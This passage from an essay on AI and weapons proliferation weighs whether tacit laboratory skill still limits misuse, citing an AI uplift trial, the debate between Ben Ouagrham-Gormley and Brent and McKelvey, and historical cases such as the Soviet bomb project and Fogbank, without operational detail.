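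If that is right, models should help more when the person in the laboratory is already competent. One experiment is consistent with this. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes to a standard method of copying DNA, and that scientists at the company Red Queen Bio had carried them out. The best combination of changes made the method 79 times as efficient. The experiment had no comparison group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the gain scientists could have made by themselves.

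### Does unwritten skill still protect against misuse?

These results matter to an older dispute about whether a lack of tacit knowledge still prevents the spread of dangerous weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that it had done so for decades. Large state programmes struggled to repeat their own work at new sites. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and members with scientific training, but still failed to make an effective biological weapon. She argues that the skill lay in teams that had worked together for years, and that secrecy and bad management kept such teams from forming.

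Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by RAND. They think developers have relied too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge when judging their models safe. In their view, people can put most of the necessary skill into words, and determined individuals have taught themselves dangerous technical work from written sources before. They put questions to several models released in 2024 and judged that these could already give useful guidance on difficult laboratory work.

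The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of unwritten knowledge. A model might well supply a detail that nobody thought to write down, such as the handling error that destroyed so many of Iran's centrifuges, but it can't pass on manual skill in the same way. The Active Site trial suggests that a lack of such skill, or something like it, was still a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025. The trial also supports Brent and McKelvey a little, because most of its estimates pointed towards some benefit. Today's models are much better than those in the trial, so its result offers no lasting reassurance.

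The trial is also a poor guide to what a government could do. A state with a weapons programme would use engineers and technicians rather than novices. They would be experienced in related work but new to this particular job, and advice might help such people most. No one with that background took part in the trial, and a government that tested models on such people would be unlikely to publish the results.

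### What this help would have changed in the earlier cases

A model would have been most useful to the Soviet bomb project for reading the stolen documents, because secrecy kept them from most of Kurchatov's specialists. On a guarded computer, a model could have read all 10,000 pages, translated them, compared Fuchs's account with Hall's and answered specialists' questions without revealing the source. The Stasi could have used one to pick out the small share of its reports that were valuable.

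An AI model would also have helped Tupolev's engineers calculate the thickness of the bomber's skin, although ordinary software now does much of that work. The factory workers in Kazan could have learned faster from a model that explained things in their language as often as they needed, but they would still have needed time at the machines.

But much of the delay had other causes. Advice would not have supplied the uranium Kurchatov needed or the tyres Tupolev needed. A model might have helped the managers of the Moscow Electrode Plant choose new equipment for making graphite, but somebody would still have had to build and install it.

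A model might help partly with faults that appear only in use. The Fogbank engineers needed an impurity that their records apparently did not identify as important, and a model reading the same records would not have found it there. It might have suggested an impurity as a possible cause sooner, but the engineers would then have had to make new batches to check. Better diagnosis might similarly have reduced the number of jet engines that China's engineers blew up in ground tests, but they would still have had to build and run each new version.
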